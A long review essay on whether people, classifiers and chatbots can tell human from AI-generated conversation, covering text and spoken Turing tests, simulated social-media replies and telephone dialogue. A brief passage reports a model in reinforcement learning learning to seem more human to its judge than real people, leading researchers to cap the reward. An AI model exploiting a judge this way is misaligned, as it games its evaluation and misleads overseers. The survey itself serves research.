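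Averaged over human and machine captions, people were right 56.5% of the time and the classifier 77.5%. No judge can average better than (1 + D)/2, where D is the distance between human and machine captions. People's accuracy therefore implies only that D is at least 0.13, while the classifier's implies that it is at least 0.55. Both judged the same collection of captions, so people missed or misread differences that the classifier detected.

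Zhang and colleagues compared punctuation, parts of speech, word frequency, and the length of words and sentences, and found no feature or set of features that reliably separated people from machines across tasks. In the colour task, a classifier given only the colour names, without the photos, still did better than chance, which the researchers put down to the long tail of unusual answers that people give. This difference shows only across many answers, as it did with Hashimoto and colleagues' headlines.

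People and the classifier disagreed most strikingly about BlenderBot, an older chatbot from Meta. When it talked to another machine, human judges called it human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for speakers in conversations between two people. The classifier detected BlenderBot more easily than any other chatbot. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people follow the conversation as a whole, while the classifier, which saw one sentence at a time, picks up statistical regularities.

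Judges also recognised machines more often in conversations between a person and a machine (56% of the time) than in conversations between two machines (43%). This fits Jones and Bergen's view that comparing two speakers is easier than judging one.

The classifiers had trained on far more examples than any person saw, so the researchers retrained them on as few examples as people received in a practice phase with feedback (40 for captions). People then did better than the classifiers on captions and colours, and about equally well on conversation. The classifiers still did better on word associations, objects and eye movements. Practice improved people's accuracy only slightly, and none of the gains was statistically significant.

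The classifiers' training data also included other answers from the systems they were judging. On systems absent from training, they still beat people at judging captions and word associations but were slightly worse at judging conversation. The conversation classifier had therefore partly learned patterns specific to particular chatbots. Pooling the systems also hides large differences between them. The eye-movement classifier detected the weakest system 94% of the time and the best only 52%.

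The human judges' errors on eye movements are weak evidence about the machines. When the researchers laid the same eye movements over different photos, judges were right only half the time, which suggests that people can't read eye movements well enough to judge them. But the judges noticed blatant oddities, such as a gaze fixed on one random point, 82% of the time.

The researchers later had GPT-4o do all six tasks without special training. Judges' accuracy against it ranged from 44% to 56%. Most of the specialised systems did worse, but the caption figures show that a large difference can remain even when human judges are close to chance.

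### Asking a chatbot for its verdict

The simplest way to make a machine judge is to show a chatbot a conversation and ask who wrote it. This often works badly. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that seven chatbots identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. Even if only a quarter of those tests had included an AI participant, the chatbots would have identified about one in eight. Telling whether they were guessing or calling nearly everyone human would require knowing how they judged real people.

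In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), Rathi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to judge 500 transcripts from Jones and Bergen's 2023 test, half with human witnesses and half with machines. The original judges were right in about 65% of these games, GPT-4 in 36% and GPT-3.5 in 31%. GPT-4 judged humans to be human in only 35% of cases, but judged the most successful GPT-4 witness to be human in 71%. Both models identified ELIZA as a machine every time.

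GPT-4's score was so far below 50% that it must have responded to some real difference between people and machines but interpreted it backwards. Reversing all its verdicts would have made it right 64% of the time, almost as often as the people who had asked the questions.

The main difference between a chatbot's opinion and a trained classifier is that the chatbot has to rely on what its training text suggests about how people and machines write. The request doesn't specify which clues work for these particular witnesses. If the chatbot associates slang with people, a model told to use slang will fool it. A classifier starts without that assumption and can learn from labelled examples that slang suggests a witness is a machine, as Hasan and colleagues' classifier did with the three-party transcripts. In the same study, a classifier that learned how to weigh GPT-5's ratings was more accurate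 than GPT-5's own verdicts.

ChatGPT was a poor judge of Zhang and colleagues' conversations when they simply asked it for a verdict, but it improved after they showed it one conversation with the speakers labelled. It then correctly identified 59% of the human speakers and 56% of the machines, about as well as the human judges did. Its success came almost entirely from conversations between a person and a machine, and it was close to chance when both speakers were human or both were machines.

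A language model can also be used as a detector by computing how probable a text is under the model. Text from language models tends to be more probable than human text, because the models favour likely words. Rathi and colleagues describe earlier work in which a model with only 125 million parameters detected GPT-4's text with 90% accuracy using a method of this kind. A chatbot asked for its judgement doesn't do this calculation, so it can answer wrongly even when its probabilities would identify the text as machine-written.

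Chatbots aren't always worse judges than people, though. Given no examples, ChatGPT beat human judges on all three of Zhang and colleagues' vision tasks, by up to eight percentage points on eye movements, but it lost by nearly ten points on captions.

### Reading a conversation and asking the questions

Rathi and colleagues also gave the 500 transcripts to 109 students, who read 50 each. The students were right 49% of the time, against 65% for the judges who had held the conversations. They called the best GPT-4 witness human 78% of the time and real people 58%. Unlike the students, the original judges could follow up a suspicious answer and see how long replies took. Most of the original judges were also recruited through social media, and this difference between the groups could explain part of the gap. The students became somewhat more accurate as they went on, even without feedback. Many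 said they began by looking for formal writing and good grammar, and later grew suspicious of forced slang and excessive informality.

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger gap when they let judges ask questions. Their judges used a phone app to question a person and GPT-3.5 side by side, and identified the machine every time, even when the human witnesses tried to pass as machines. According to Antipov, there were only ten of these conversations. Some of GPT-3.5's replies also made the machine easier to identify by stating that it was an AI program and couldn't answer. Its timing and message lengths differed from those of people typing on phones.

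In a follow-up with 28 people and 188 trials, the researchers used Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, with its safeguards switched off. The judges now made some mistakes, but they became more accurate as conversations went on. Jones and Bergen's judges had called GPT-3.5 human in half of their games in 2024, so its total failure in the phone app was probably due in large part to the set-up. When a model begins a refusal with "I am an artificial intelligence program", it fails because of what it says, but we learn very little about whether it could have given a human answer.

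### A test in Finnish and one among climbers

Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen expected a language model to do worse in Finnish than in English because there is less Finnish text to train on and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. Also, even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, had trouble passing as majority Finns in earlier imitation games. *Cultural Competence in Context* describes the three-party test of ChatGPT 5.2 they ran in May 2026. Each judge sent a question to a person and the model, saw both answers at once, and said which they thought was human and why. Judges did this at least three times before giving a final verdict. Games had no time limit and lasted from 30 to 100 minutes.

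Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 were too uncertain to count either way. The model therefore passed by the researchers' criterion that the judges' accuracy should not differ significantly from chance. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy could still be as high as two-thirds.

The researchers described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to suggest a prompt that would make a language model a believable imitator. It proposed the persona of a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who writes short, sometimes incomplete sentences, uses everyday expressions, forgets details and avoids balanced arguments. Bergen had suggested that models fail without a persona because they can't work out what would make them seem human. ChatGPT 5.2 could work this out when asked to as a separate step. The researchers added one instruction to its prompt, to match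 the length of the human witness's answer, which removed a clue that judges might have used.

Judges did worst when they relied on language. Segersven and Henttonen scored each way of judging by subtracting wrong verdicts from correct ones and dividing by the total, including uncertain verdicts. A score of 1 means the judges were always right, and 0 means they did no better than chance. Judgements based on wording, grammar or slang scored −0.35. Those based on memories, tastes and feelings scored 0.14, and those based on what AI can and can't do scored 0.29. In 23 rounds, judges explicitly took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. They were right in two, wrong in 15 and uncertain in six.

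In one round, a judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One said not to worry so much about what others think and to do the things you like. The other recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin on turning 18. The judge decided the first witness was human because of a missing comma and a colloquial verb form, but that witness was the model. The second answer was more specific, which might have been a better clue, though one example isn't enough to establish that.

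In earlier imitation games between people, language was the most reliable clue for spotting impostors, because outsiders rarely master a group's way of speaking. A language model can master it, so the clue fails here. The model's style helped it pass, as did the judges' outdated belief that a machine couldn't write colloquial Finnish.

A group with more specialised knowledge may ask better questions. Segersven and Henttonen also discuss a 2025 test among rock climbers, in which a language model's style was good enough and it was fluent in climbing slang and facts, but it couldn't talk convincingly about bodily experiences such as fear, or about the discipline of training. In the Finnish test, only 14 judgements drew on physical and sensory experience, and they were right as often as wrong. The newer model may have been better at such answers, or the judges may have had no shared experience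 as distinctive as climbing to ask about.

### Speech

In a spoken Turing test, the judge hears a voice as well as words. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues tested nine systems that listen and reply in speech, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Volunteers recorded conversations of 20 to 60 seconds with them in a studio. Then 397 people listened to recordings in an online game, in English or Chinese, and said whether the second speaker was human. They made 2,968 judgements by September 2025, so the results don't cover voice systems released since then.

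Listeners called real people human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The best conversational system, Kimi-K1.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached 31% in English, and the worst result was 7%. The highest figure for any machine, 38%, was for a text-to-speech program that read prepared scripts and didn't have to hold a conversation. All the machines failed, even though the researchers had removed several obvious clues. They discarded recordings in which a system revealed that it was a machine, evened out pauses and volume, and left out many human conversations with interruptions, which most of the systems couldn't handle.

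Annotators rated the recordings on 18 traits to find out what made the machines recognisable. The systems came close to people in remembering what had been said, staying coherent and pronouncing words correctly. They did badly on rhythm, intonation, stress and vocal emotion, and rarely said "um" or made breathing sounds. They also spoke formally, like written text, and agreed and apologised too much. One replied to a plan for a five-day trip around Korea with "That's absolutely amazing—fantastic choice!" Experts who knew which speakers were machines then revised 29% of the ratings, so their expectations could have influenced the results.

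The text-to-speech recordings give some independent evidence that sound matters. Some of their scripts were lightly edited human conversations and GPT-4o wrote the rest, yet the best English voice was still 49 percentage points behind real people. The results combine both kinds of script, so they can't show how much of the gap would remain with human words alone. The scripted voices did better than most of the conversational systems, which suggests that the systems' wording or manner of responding also hurt them. The systems failed mainly because of how they sounded, and partly because of style and content.

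Listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for those least familiar. Jones and Bergen had found no such consistent effect in text chats, but the 33 AI experts in Zhang and colleagues' study were better than other judges at recognising machine answers.

Li and colleagues also gave the recordings to nine models that can process sound and asked whether the second speaker's voice was AI-generated. The models were right 45% of the time on average, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 63% of the time. People were right 73% of the time. Only a third of the test recordings had a human second speaker, so a judge who always answered "machine" would have been right about 67% of the time. An audio version of GPT-4o correctly identified 96% of the human speakers but only 27% of the conversational systems and almost none of the text-to-speech voices, because it labelled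 nearly every speaker human.

The researchers then trained one of the nine, Qwen2.5-Omni from Alibaba, which had been right 42% of the time when they simply asked it. Ordinary training on labelled recordings raised this to only 57%. They also trained a classifier on the model's internal representation of each recording. The classifier first learned to predict the annotators' 18 ratings and then how much weight to give each one. It was right 96% of the time overall and 93% of the time on text-to-speech voices, which were absent from its training data.

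## Model-written replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit

In a Turing test, a witness can give any answer a person might give, and there is no single right answer. Social media allows a stricter comparison because people's real replies are on record. Researchers can have a model reply to a post in place of someone who already replied, then check whether its reply looks human and whether it says what that person said.

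In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) compared model-written replies with real ones on X, Bluesky and Reddit. The settings that made a model's replies harder to detect also made them less like the real replies, so the researchers concluded that the two goals conflict. If this holds generally, making a model pass for human makes it a worse stand-in for the person it imitates. But their evidence for a conflict is weaker than their conclusion suggests, and several studies from 2026 made progress on both goals at once.

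### Replying in someone's place

Pagan and colleagues sampled 20 real replies from each of 250 users of X (formerly Twitter), 492 users of the Reddit forum r/politics, and 59 groups of similar accounts on Bluesky, a smaller platform that resembles X. A model received the message that the user had answered, but not the rest of the conversation, and wrote a one-sentence reply. Its persona prompt described the user's interests and way of writing, based on a summary that GPT-4o had made of the user's other replies.

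All nine models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Eight had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the ninth was Llama 3.1 70B. Researchers often simulate social media with small models because they are cheap to run many times, but none of the nine was a leading model even in November 2025. Four were base models, and the other five had further training, mostly as assistants.

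The first measure, detectability, is the accuracy of a trained classifier. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model that is easy to adapt for sorting texts, to tell model replies from human messages, using equal numbers of each. They tested it on texts not used in training and averaged the results of three runs. They gave BERT only the replies, without the posts, so a reply could pass as human even if it had nothing to do with the post.

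The second measure, semantic similarity, compares the model's reply with the one the user actually wrote. A program turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For vectors a and b, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated.

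Neither number shows how the replies differ, so the researchers ran two more analyses. They trained another classifier on features that people can interpret, such as word count, emojis, sentiment and toxicity (a score for abusive language), and ranked the features by how much the classifier relied on them. They also counted words in 194 categories, such as politics, affection and aggression, and tested which categories differed between people and models.

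### How easily a classifier spots the replies

With the persona prompt, BERT's accuracy was at least 85% for every model on every platform, so the distance D between human and model replies was at least 0.7. Base models were the hardest to detect, and replies on X were harder to detect than those on Bluesky or Reddit. Llama 3.1 70B was no harder to detect than models a tenth of its size. Asking the models for a single sentence may have made detection easier, since the real users had no such limit and word count was one of the more useful features on Bluesky and Reddit.

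The researchers then built up the prompt in steps, starting from a bare request for a reply:

- Adding the persona description made almost no difference, and it made some models slightly easier to detect.
- Adding ten of the user's past replies lowered BERT's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points.
- Adding related posts from the user's history lowered it by another 2 to 10 points.
- Fine-tuning the model, that is, training it further on real replies from the platform, had mixed effects. It helped several instruction-tuned models but made some base models much easier to detect.

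The best combination for each model typically lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points compared with the persona prompt. Accuracy for the base models was then between 75% and 85%, still far above chance.

Fine-tuning did better in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (Münker, Schwager and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Qwen3 8B three of a user's past replies on X and had it write the next one, either with prompting alone or after fine-tuning. A classifier then sorted English texts into human, prompted and fine-tuned. Its F1 score, which combines the share of each kind of text it found with how often it was right when it chose that label, was 0.80 for prompted replies but only about 0.65 for both human and fine-tuned ones. The German results were similar. This is consistent with Pagan and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning tended to help instruction-tuned models such as Qwen3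 8B. These models have an assistant's style that fine-tuning can remove, which base models lack.

People find these texts much harder to detect than classifiers do. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people pairs of Reddit discussions about the same post, one real and one written by a model with a short prompt and no persona. People picked the real discussion 66% of the time when GPT-4o had written the other and 56% when Llama 3 70B had. Longer discussions were not reliably easier to judge. These readers saw whole discussions and had no training examples, so their results aren't directly comparable with BERT's. Still, the gap between people and classifiers resembles the one Zhang and colleagues found for photo captions.

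### Emotional tone

Toxicity was among the most useful features for distinguishing human replies from those of nearly every model that Pagan and colleagues tested. Hashtags and emojis also helped on X at first, but much less once the models were given examples of the user's writing. With those examples, average word length became the most useful feature on all three platforms, and toxicity moved up the ranking on X and Reddit. The ranking is relative, so toxicity can move up because other features have become less useful, even if the difference in toxicity stays the same.

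The word counts also moved closer to the human ones. With the persona prompt, about 15 to 20 categories on X commonly differed between people and models. With the best settings, only seven did, and only three of the nine models showed any difference. Positive emotion still differed on X and Bluesky, and negative emotion on Reddit. Two of the models hardest for BERT to detect, Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus, were among those with the most differing categories under the persona prompt, so a model could be hard to detect and still talk about different things than people do.

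Bouleimen and colleagues asked participants how they had spotted the model-written discussions, and analysed the answers of the 58 who had been right at least 80% of the time. About half of the answers mentioned tone, particularly a lack of sarcasm, irony or humour, and about half mentioned content, such as too much agreement, needless explanation or a lack of personal stories. Some also complained of long replies, although the models were told to match the human word counts.

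Münker and colleagues found prompted replies too positive, but Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, found two of Google's Gemini models too negative. They had the models react to 2020 news stories about Covid-19 as members of 207 Reddit communities, and the models tended to be hostile when the real community had reacted positively or neutrally. In *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities*, by Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), an older Gemini model imitating users of a science forum also overstated anger and understated joy. The direction of the error seems to depend on the model, the prompt and the forum, so an instruction such as "be ruder" would not fix the problem everywhere.

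### Does sounding human cost accuracy?

Pagan and colleagues use two comparisons to argue that the two goals conflict. The first compares the persona prompt with the setting that made each model hardest to detect. With that setting, median similarity to the real reply fell from 0.34 to 0.28 on Bluesky, from 0.18 to 0.16 on X, and from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit.

The second comparison kept the hardest-to-detect setting but had each model write 20 candidate replies to every message. The researchers chose one candidate in two ways. To select for meaning, they took the candidate most similar to the user's real reply. To select for human-likeness, they took the one that a classifier was most likely to mistake for human. (This was the classifier based on interpretable features, so BERT could still serve as a separate test.) The median similarities were:

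| Replies | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Best of 20, chosen for meaning | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Best of 20, chosen to fool a classifier | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

(The persona figures differ slightly from those in the first comparison.)

Most of the gap between the last two rows comes from the method, not from a tradeoff between sounding human and matching the real reply's meaning. Pagan and colleagues used the real reply to select for meaning, then scored the selected candidate by its similarity to that same reply. The highest of 20 scores will be above average even if the candidates vary at random. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 20 is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. With a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.08, for example, the best candidate would average about 0.35, close to the Reddit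 result. Selecting for human-likeness did not use the real reply, and Pagan and colleagues acknowledge that the two procedures are "not strictly comparable". A simulator also couldn't select for meaning in practice, because the real reply is what it is supposed to predict.

Selecting replies to improve one measure, detectability or similarity, did not make the other clearly worse. Selecting to fool the classifier lowered BERT's accuracy by a further 5 to 10 points for most models, with almost no loss of similarity. Median similarities in the same settings were 0.28, 0.16 and 0.20 without selection, and 0.32, 0.17 and 0.19 with it. Selecting for meaning raised similarity a great deal, and the replies were usually about as detectable as before, or slightly less so.

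The candidate picked as most human-sounding was also the one picked as closest to the real reply 5 to 10% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Among the 20 candidates, sounding human and matching the real reply therefore look almost unrelated, so improving one may not improve the other. But there isn't a trade-off between them, because a trade-off should have put the overlap below 5%.

In the first comparison, richer prompts did lower both detectability and similarity. The drops in similarity were modest (0.06, 0.02 and 0.05) but appeared on all three platforms. Whether this means the replies became less like what people say depends on how a human reply would score.

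### What would a human reply score?

People answer the same post differently, and Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *HumanLM* that even the same user may not reproduce their own reply. A perfectly human reply could therefore have a low similarity to the one on record. Pagan and colleagues don't report how similar two people's replies to the same post are, or how similar two replies by the same person would be, so we can't tell whether a similarity of 0.20 is poor or about as good as a person would do.

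A bland reply can even score higher than a human one. Suppose many people answer a post, and scale every reply's vector to length 1. Let m be the average of these vectors and r its length, which is below 1 unless all the replies have the same vector. The average similarity between two replies picked at random is

m · m = r²

A reply whose vector points in the same direction as m has an average similarity of r to the human replies, which is larger than r². If people's replies have an average similarity of 0.16 to one another, this middle-of-the-road reply would score 0.40. It would be closer to a random person's reply, on average, than a typical person's reply would be.

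This offers another explanation for the first comparison. A model given only a persona description may write something generic that touches on the obvious point. Given examples of the user's writing, it may make a particular joke or complaint, as people do. The second reply would be harder to detect but would usually score lower, even though it is just as similar to what people say. We can't tell from the published numbers whether this happened. The researchers could test it on one popular post with many real replies by scoring each person's reply against the others, the same way they scored the model's.

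The similarity score also depends partly on wording rather than meaning. In an example from *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026), someone answered the news that July had been the hottest month on record with "LOL". "LOL the Moon???" had a distance of 0.13 from the real reply, where lower means closer, while "By a landslide in the land of make believe" had 0.26. The second expresses the same scorn as the real reply, whereas the first makes little sense but shares a word with it. Schwager and colleagues computed their vectors with a different program from Pagan and colleagues, but any score of this kind can reward shared wording. Very short replies like "LOL" also give a model little meaning to match.

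Wen and colleagues include a human reference. They treated up to five of the highest-voted comments on each news story as the community's reaction. GPT-5 labeled the tone of every comment, and they derived an attitude (positive, negative, or neutral and mixed) from that label. The Gemini models' comments matched the community's attitude 59 to 63% of the time, compared with 68% for the most popular human comment and 40% for randomly chosen tones. So although the models were wrong about four times in ten, they were only five to nine points behind a real commenter. The human figure is somewhat inflated, because the most popular comment was itself one of the five used to define the community's reaction.

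Wen and colleagues found a wider gap on a finer measure, which was whether the comments ranked the stories correctly from worst to best received. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none, was 0.57 for the most popular human comment and between 0.13 and 0.34 for the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was no better overall than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some apparent model error is therefore ordinary disagreement between people, but the models also miss differences between stories that human commenters pick up.

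### Improving style and content together

Schwager and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning brings replies closer to real ones in form, content or both. They used three 8-billion-parameter models to predict one reply for each of 650 users in English, German and Luxembourgish. In English, fine-tuning improved both form and content. Llama 3.1's replies shared more words and phrases with the real ones, and their average distance from them in meaning fell from 0.420 to 0.397. In German, wording improved but meaning barely changed. In Luxembourgish, fine-tuning corrected the length of the replies, which had been almost three times too long for one model, but Llama's replies moved further from the real ones in meaning, from 0.579 to 0.605.

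The models were probably trained on far less Luxembourgish than English. When a model is weak in a language, training on real replies may teach it what comments look like without improving its predictions of what someone would say. Language may not be the only reason, since the Luxembourgish comments came from a news site and the other two datasets came from X. Still, the English result shows that form and content can improve together.

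The same study supports Pagan and colleagues on persona descriptions. When Llama had no fine-tuning and was given only a description of an English-speaking user, it wrote replies that were nearly five times too long, with an average distance of 0.513. When it was given the user's past replies instead, it got the length about right and the distance fell to 0.428. Adding the description to the past replies lowered the distance only to 0.420.

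Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, tested the conflict more directly by training a model to be indistinguishable from particular people. Starting from Qwen3-8B, they first trained it to imitate real users' messages, then trained two versions of the result by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward. One version earned rewards for covering the same points as the real reply. The other, Turing-RL, earned rewards for passing as the user. A much larger model saw the user's past messages, the conversation so far, the real reply and the generated one, and gave a score s from 1 (the real reply is clearly the user's) to 7 (the generated one is). The reward was

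(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

so nothing above 5 earned any extra. In early experiments, the model had learned to seem more human to the judge than actual people did, and the cap removed the incentive to do this.

On posts from Reddit forums that were not in the training data, Turing-RL matched the content of real replies about as well as the version trained to match content, and both did better than the starting model. Participants compared generated replies with real ones after reading some of the user's history. They chose the generated reply 50% of the time for Turing-RL, 52% for the content-trained version and 41% for the starting model. These results are rough because participants found Reddit hard to judge. In conversations with chatbots, which were easier to judge, they chose Turing-RL's messages 57% of the time and the content-trained version's 50%.

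Training a model to pass as human therefore did not make it less accurate, at least at this size. One likely reason is that the judge, unlike BERT, was given the conversation and the user's history, so a reply that made no sense for that user would score lower. The training also penalised replies whose length differed too much from the real reply's.

Wang and colleagues still found that sounding human and matching what the user said don't always go together. GPT-5, with no special training, covered more of the real users' points on Reddit than the small trained models did, but its long, heavily hedged replies sounded like an assistant's. The length of its replies probably helped it cover those points, and it seemed hardly more human than the untrained Qwen3-8B. In a separate test, Turing-RL seemed about as human when given only a summary of the user's traits as when given their past messages,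 but with only the summary it was worse at matching the user's real reply.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to work out the user's stance, emotions, goals and similar states before writing, because a model trained only to copy replies may pick up habits such as frequent emojis and miss the point. They had 111 people answer a Reddit post and compare their answers with those of three models. Of the participants, 56% rated the new model's reply as mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, compared with 45% for the best alternative. The new model also received the highest ratings for sounding human. Asking people to compare replies with their own avoids some problems with a similarity score, since the writer knows which differences matter, but someone who has just read a plausible answer may overestimate how close it is to their own.

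These studies show that the conflict is not a general property of language models. However, they changed the training, the judge and the measure of content rather than repeating Pagan and colleagues' experiment with a larger model. Their successes come mostly from models with 8 billion parameters, and none of the studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

### Many replies to the same post

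A model can do well on single replies and still produce an unrealistic discussion. *ThreadBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about trouble signing in to a streaming service. In the simulated discussion, one user after another said that if signing in had worked the day before, the app must be at fault. In the real one, people described a workaround, objected that another suggestion reduced picture quality, and told the original poster to buy their own subscription.

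Yu and colleagues compared simulated and real Reddit discussions on twelve measures, including repetition, personal stories, politeness, disagreement and how far replies branch. A simulator passes a measure if two statistical tests show no significant difference between 150 simulated discussions and 150 real ones. As a check, the researchers compared sets of real discussions with each other, which passed 94% of the time. Pagan and colleagues' similarity scores lack this kind of human baseline.

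Two existing simulators, OASIS and SynthPAI, passed at most 17% of the measures in any subject area, even when they ran on the 2026 models GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A new method passed between 58% and 100%. It has a model read a real discussion of the post, plan what each comment should contribute, and then write new comments to fit the plan. The method copies the real discussion's reply structure, which makes the measures of branching easier to pass. It also writes up to three drafts and combines the parts that best match target values on the measures. With a single draft, it passed between 25% and 67%, which better reflects what the planning achieved. Even with three drafts, the method was least reliable on politeness, disagreement and comment length.

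Human judges missed most of these differences. Yu and colleagues showed 436 people pairs of discussions, one real and one simulated, and let them answer that they couldn't tell which was real. By majority vote, they failed to identify the real discussion in 61% of pairs with OASIS and 59% with SynthPAI, although both had failed nearly every measure. They failed in 79% of pairs with the new method.

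Models also repeat themselves when they answer the same message many times. *Semantic Variability of Replies Across LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini and models from the GPT-5.4 family in conversations designed for assessment. Each model wrote 100 replies to a message. Replies from the same model had an average similarity of 0.72 to 0.80, compared with 0.44 to 0.60 for replies from different models. The models' replies were consistently unlike the human ones. A forum filled by one model would therefore contain far fewer distinct opinions than readers would expect from the number of accounts.

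Matching the overall mix of replies is not enough either, because a model can learn how often to be sarcastic without learning which stories people are sarcastic about. In Wen and colleagues' study, about 22% of the real comments were sarcastic. Gemini 2.5 Pro was sarcastic 37% of the time when it had no information about the community. When it received the community's name and description and reasoned step by step, the figure fell to 22%, but its comments matched the tone of at least one real comment on the same story only 31% of the time, down from 36%.

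## Model-written conversations compared with recorded ones

Besides giving suitable replies, people on the telephone have to start the conversation, show that they are listening, take turns and agree when to hang up. Researchers can compare recordings of such calls with conversations in which a model writes one or all of the parts. These comparisons cover longer stretches of behaviour than a judge sees in a five-minute Turing test.

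### Telephone calls between strangers

Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, took 200 calls from Switchboard, a collection of about 2,500 telephone calls in which strangers talked about an assigned topic. They had four models write matching conversations, with the same topics and with speakers of the same gender, age and education. The models were GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were leading models of 2023 and 2024; Vicuna, a small chat model; and Wayfarer, a larger model trained for role-play.

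GPT-4 and Claude each wrote two sets of calls, one turn at a time. For one set, they were also instructed to use "oh", "okay" and "uh-huh" to make the conversation sound natural. Vicuna and Wayfarer couldn't write turn by turn and produced each call all at once, so differences between the models may partly come from the method.

| Calls | Words per turn | Similarity in meaning, earlier and later | Long excerpts judged human |
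|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 14 | 0.57, 0.55 | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 53 | 0.80, 0.83 | 35% |
| GPT-4, told to use "oh" etc. | 56 | 0.78, 0.81 | 32% |
| Claude | 84 | 0.83, 0.85 | 48% |
| Claude, told to use "oh" etc. | 78 | 0.84, 0.86 | 24% |
| Vicuna | 17 | 0.57, 0.55 | 18% |
| Wayfarer | 19 | 0.62, 0.61 | 16% |

The most obvious difference is turn length. Claude's turns were about six times as long as people's in the main part of the call and ten times as long in the closing. Mayor and colleagues doubt that anyone would say such turns aloud, because they would be too taxing for most speakers to plan and would try any listener's patience.

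### How closely speakers match each other

People tend to reuse each other's words and sentence structures in conversation, which researchers call conversational alignment. Mayor and colleagues measured it by comparing each turn with the next, for ten pairs of turns after the speakers had reached their topic. GPT-4 and Claude scored higher than people on shared words, grammar and meaning. Their scores for grammar and meaning also rose between the first five pairs and the last five, while the recorded speakers' scores fell slightly.

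Mayor and colleagues attribute this partly to excessive agreement. Under the basic prompt, GPT-4 opened 24% of its turns with "absolutely" and used "I couldn't agree more" in another 7.5%.

Turn length could also explain much of the gap. The program that scored meaning adds up the vectors of all the words in a turn, then takes the cosine between the sums for two turns. Suppose each word's vector consists of a part common to all talk on the topic and a random part. For two turns of n words each, the similarity is then about

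n / (n + k)

where k depends on how large the random part is. Setting k to 10.5 gives 0.57 for turns of 14 words, as in the recorded calls. The same formula gives 0.62 for 17 words, 0.83 for 53 and 0.89 for 84. The actual scores for Vicuna, GPT-4 and Claude at those lengths began at 0.57, 0.80 and 0.83. The speakers in this calculation ignore each other completely, and longer turns still look more aligned because the random parts average out.

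The calculation is rough, since real turns vary in length and the program discards turns shorter than three words. It also doesn't explain why the models' scores rose during the call, unless their turns grew longer too. But the table is still only weak evidence that models imitate their partners too much, because Mayor and colleagues did not adjust for turn length, and the two models with short turns had scores close to people's.

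Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, used a measure that avoids most of this problem. They checked whether the grammatical rules a speaker used in the second half of a conversation were ones the partner had used in the first half. They then ran the same check against a speaker from an unrelated conversation to estimate how much overlap to expect by chance. They also controlled for how common each rule was and how many different rules the first-half speaker had used.

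In Switchboard, the odds that the partner had used a grammar rule of average frequency were about 26% higher than the odds that an unrelated speaker had. When GPT-4o talked to itself, with each side assigned a different way of speaking, they were about 22% higher. The two figures are well within each other's margin of error. GPT-4o's turns were also about as long as those in Switchboard. On this evidence, a model can adapt its grammar about as much as people do. However, the researchers had to exclude 12 of the 136 conversations because GPT-4o got stuck repeating itself.

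The adaptation continued steadily through the conversation. Kandra and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model has the exact text of everything said so far, while people can't remember a conversation word for word. They avoid calling it "alignment" because, in people, the term implies mental processes that GPT-4o may not have. Both speakers were copies of the same model, so the experiment doesn't show how a model adapts when it works with a person.

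Adaptation among people also depends on rank, and speakers of lower status tend to adjust to those of higher status more than the reverse. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, tested six models in roles such as school principal and teacher, or judge and lawyer. They measured eight types of small words, including articles, prepositions and pronouns. For example, if pronouns make up 1% of the words when principals talk to each other and 4% when teachers do, a principal who uses more than 2.5% (the midpoint) with a teacher has moved towards the teacher's style. A speaker's score is the number of word types on which they move towards their partner's style.

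The four open models scored between 6.0 and 7.1, so they coordinated on most word types. The lower-status speaker scored slightly higher in each, but the differences were not statistically significant. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored about 4, the score expected by chance. Vijjini and colleagues conclude that most models reproduce the general pattern with a weaker difference between ranks. The scores support this for coordination itself, but the experiment didn't reliably detect a difference between ranks, which would be needed to show sensitivity to status. It also didn't score human conversations in the same way, so a score of 7 could be more coordination than people show.

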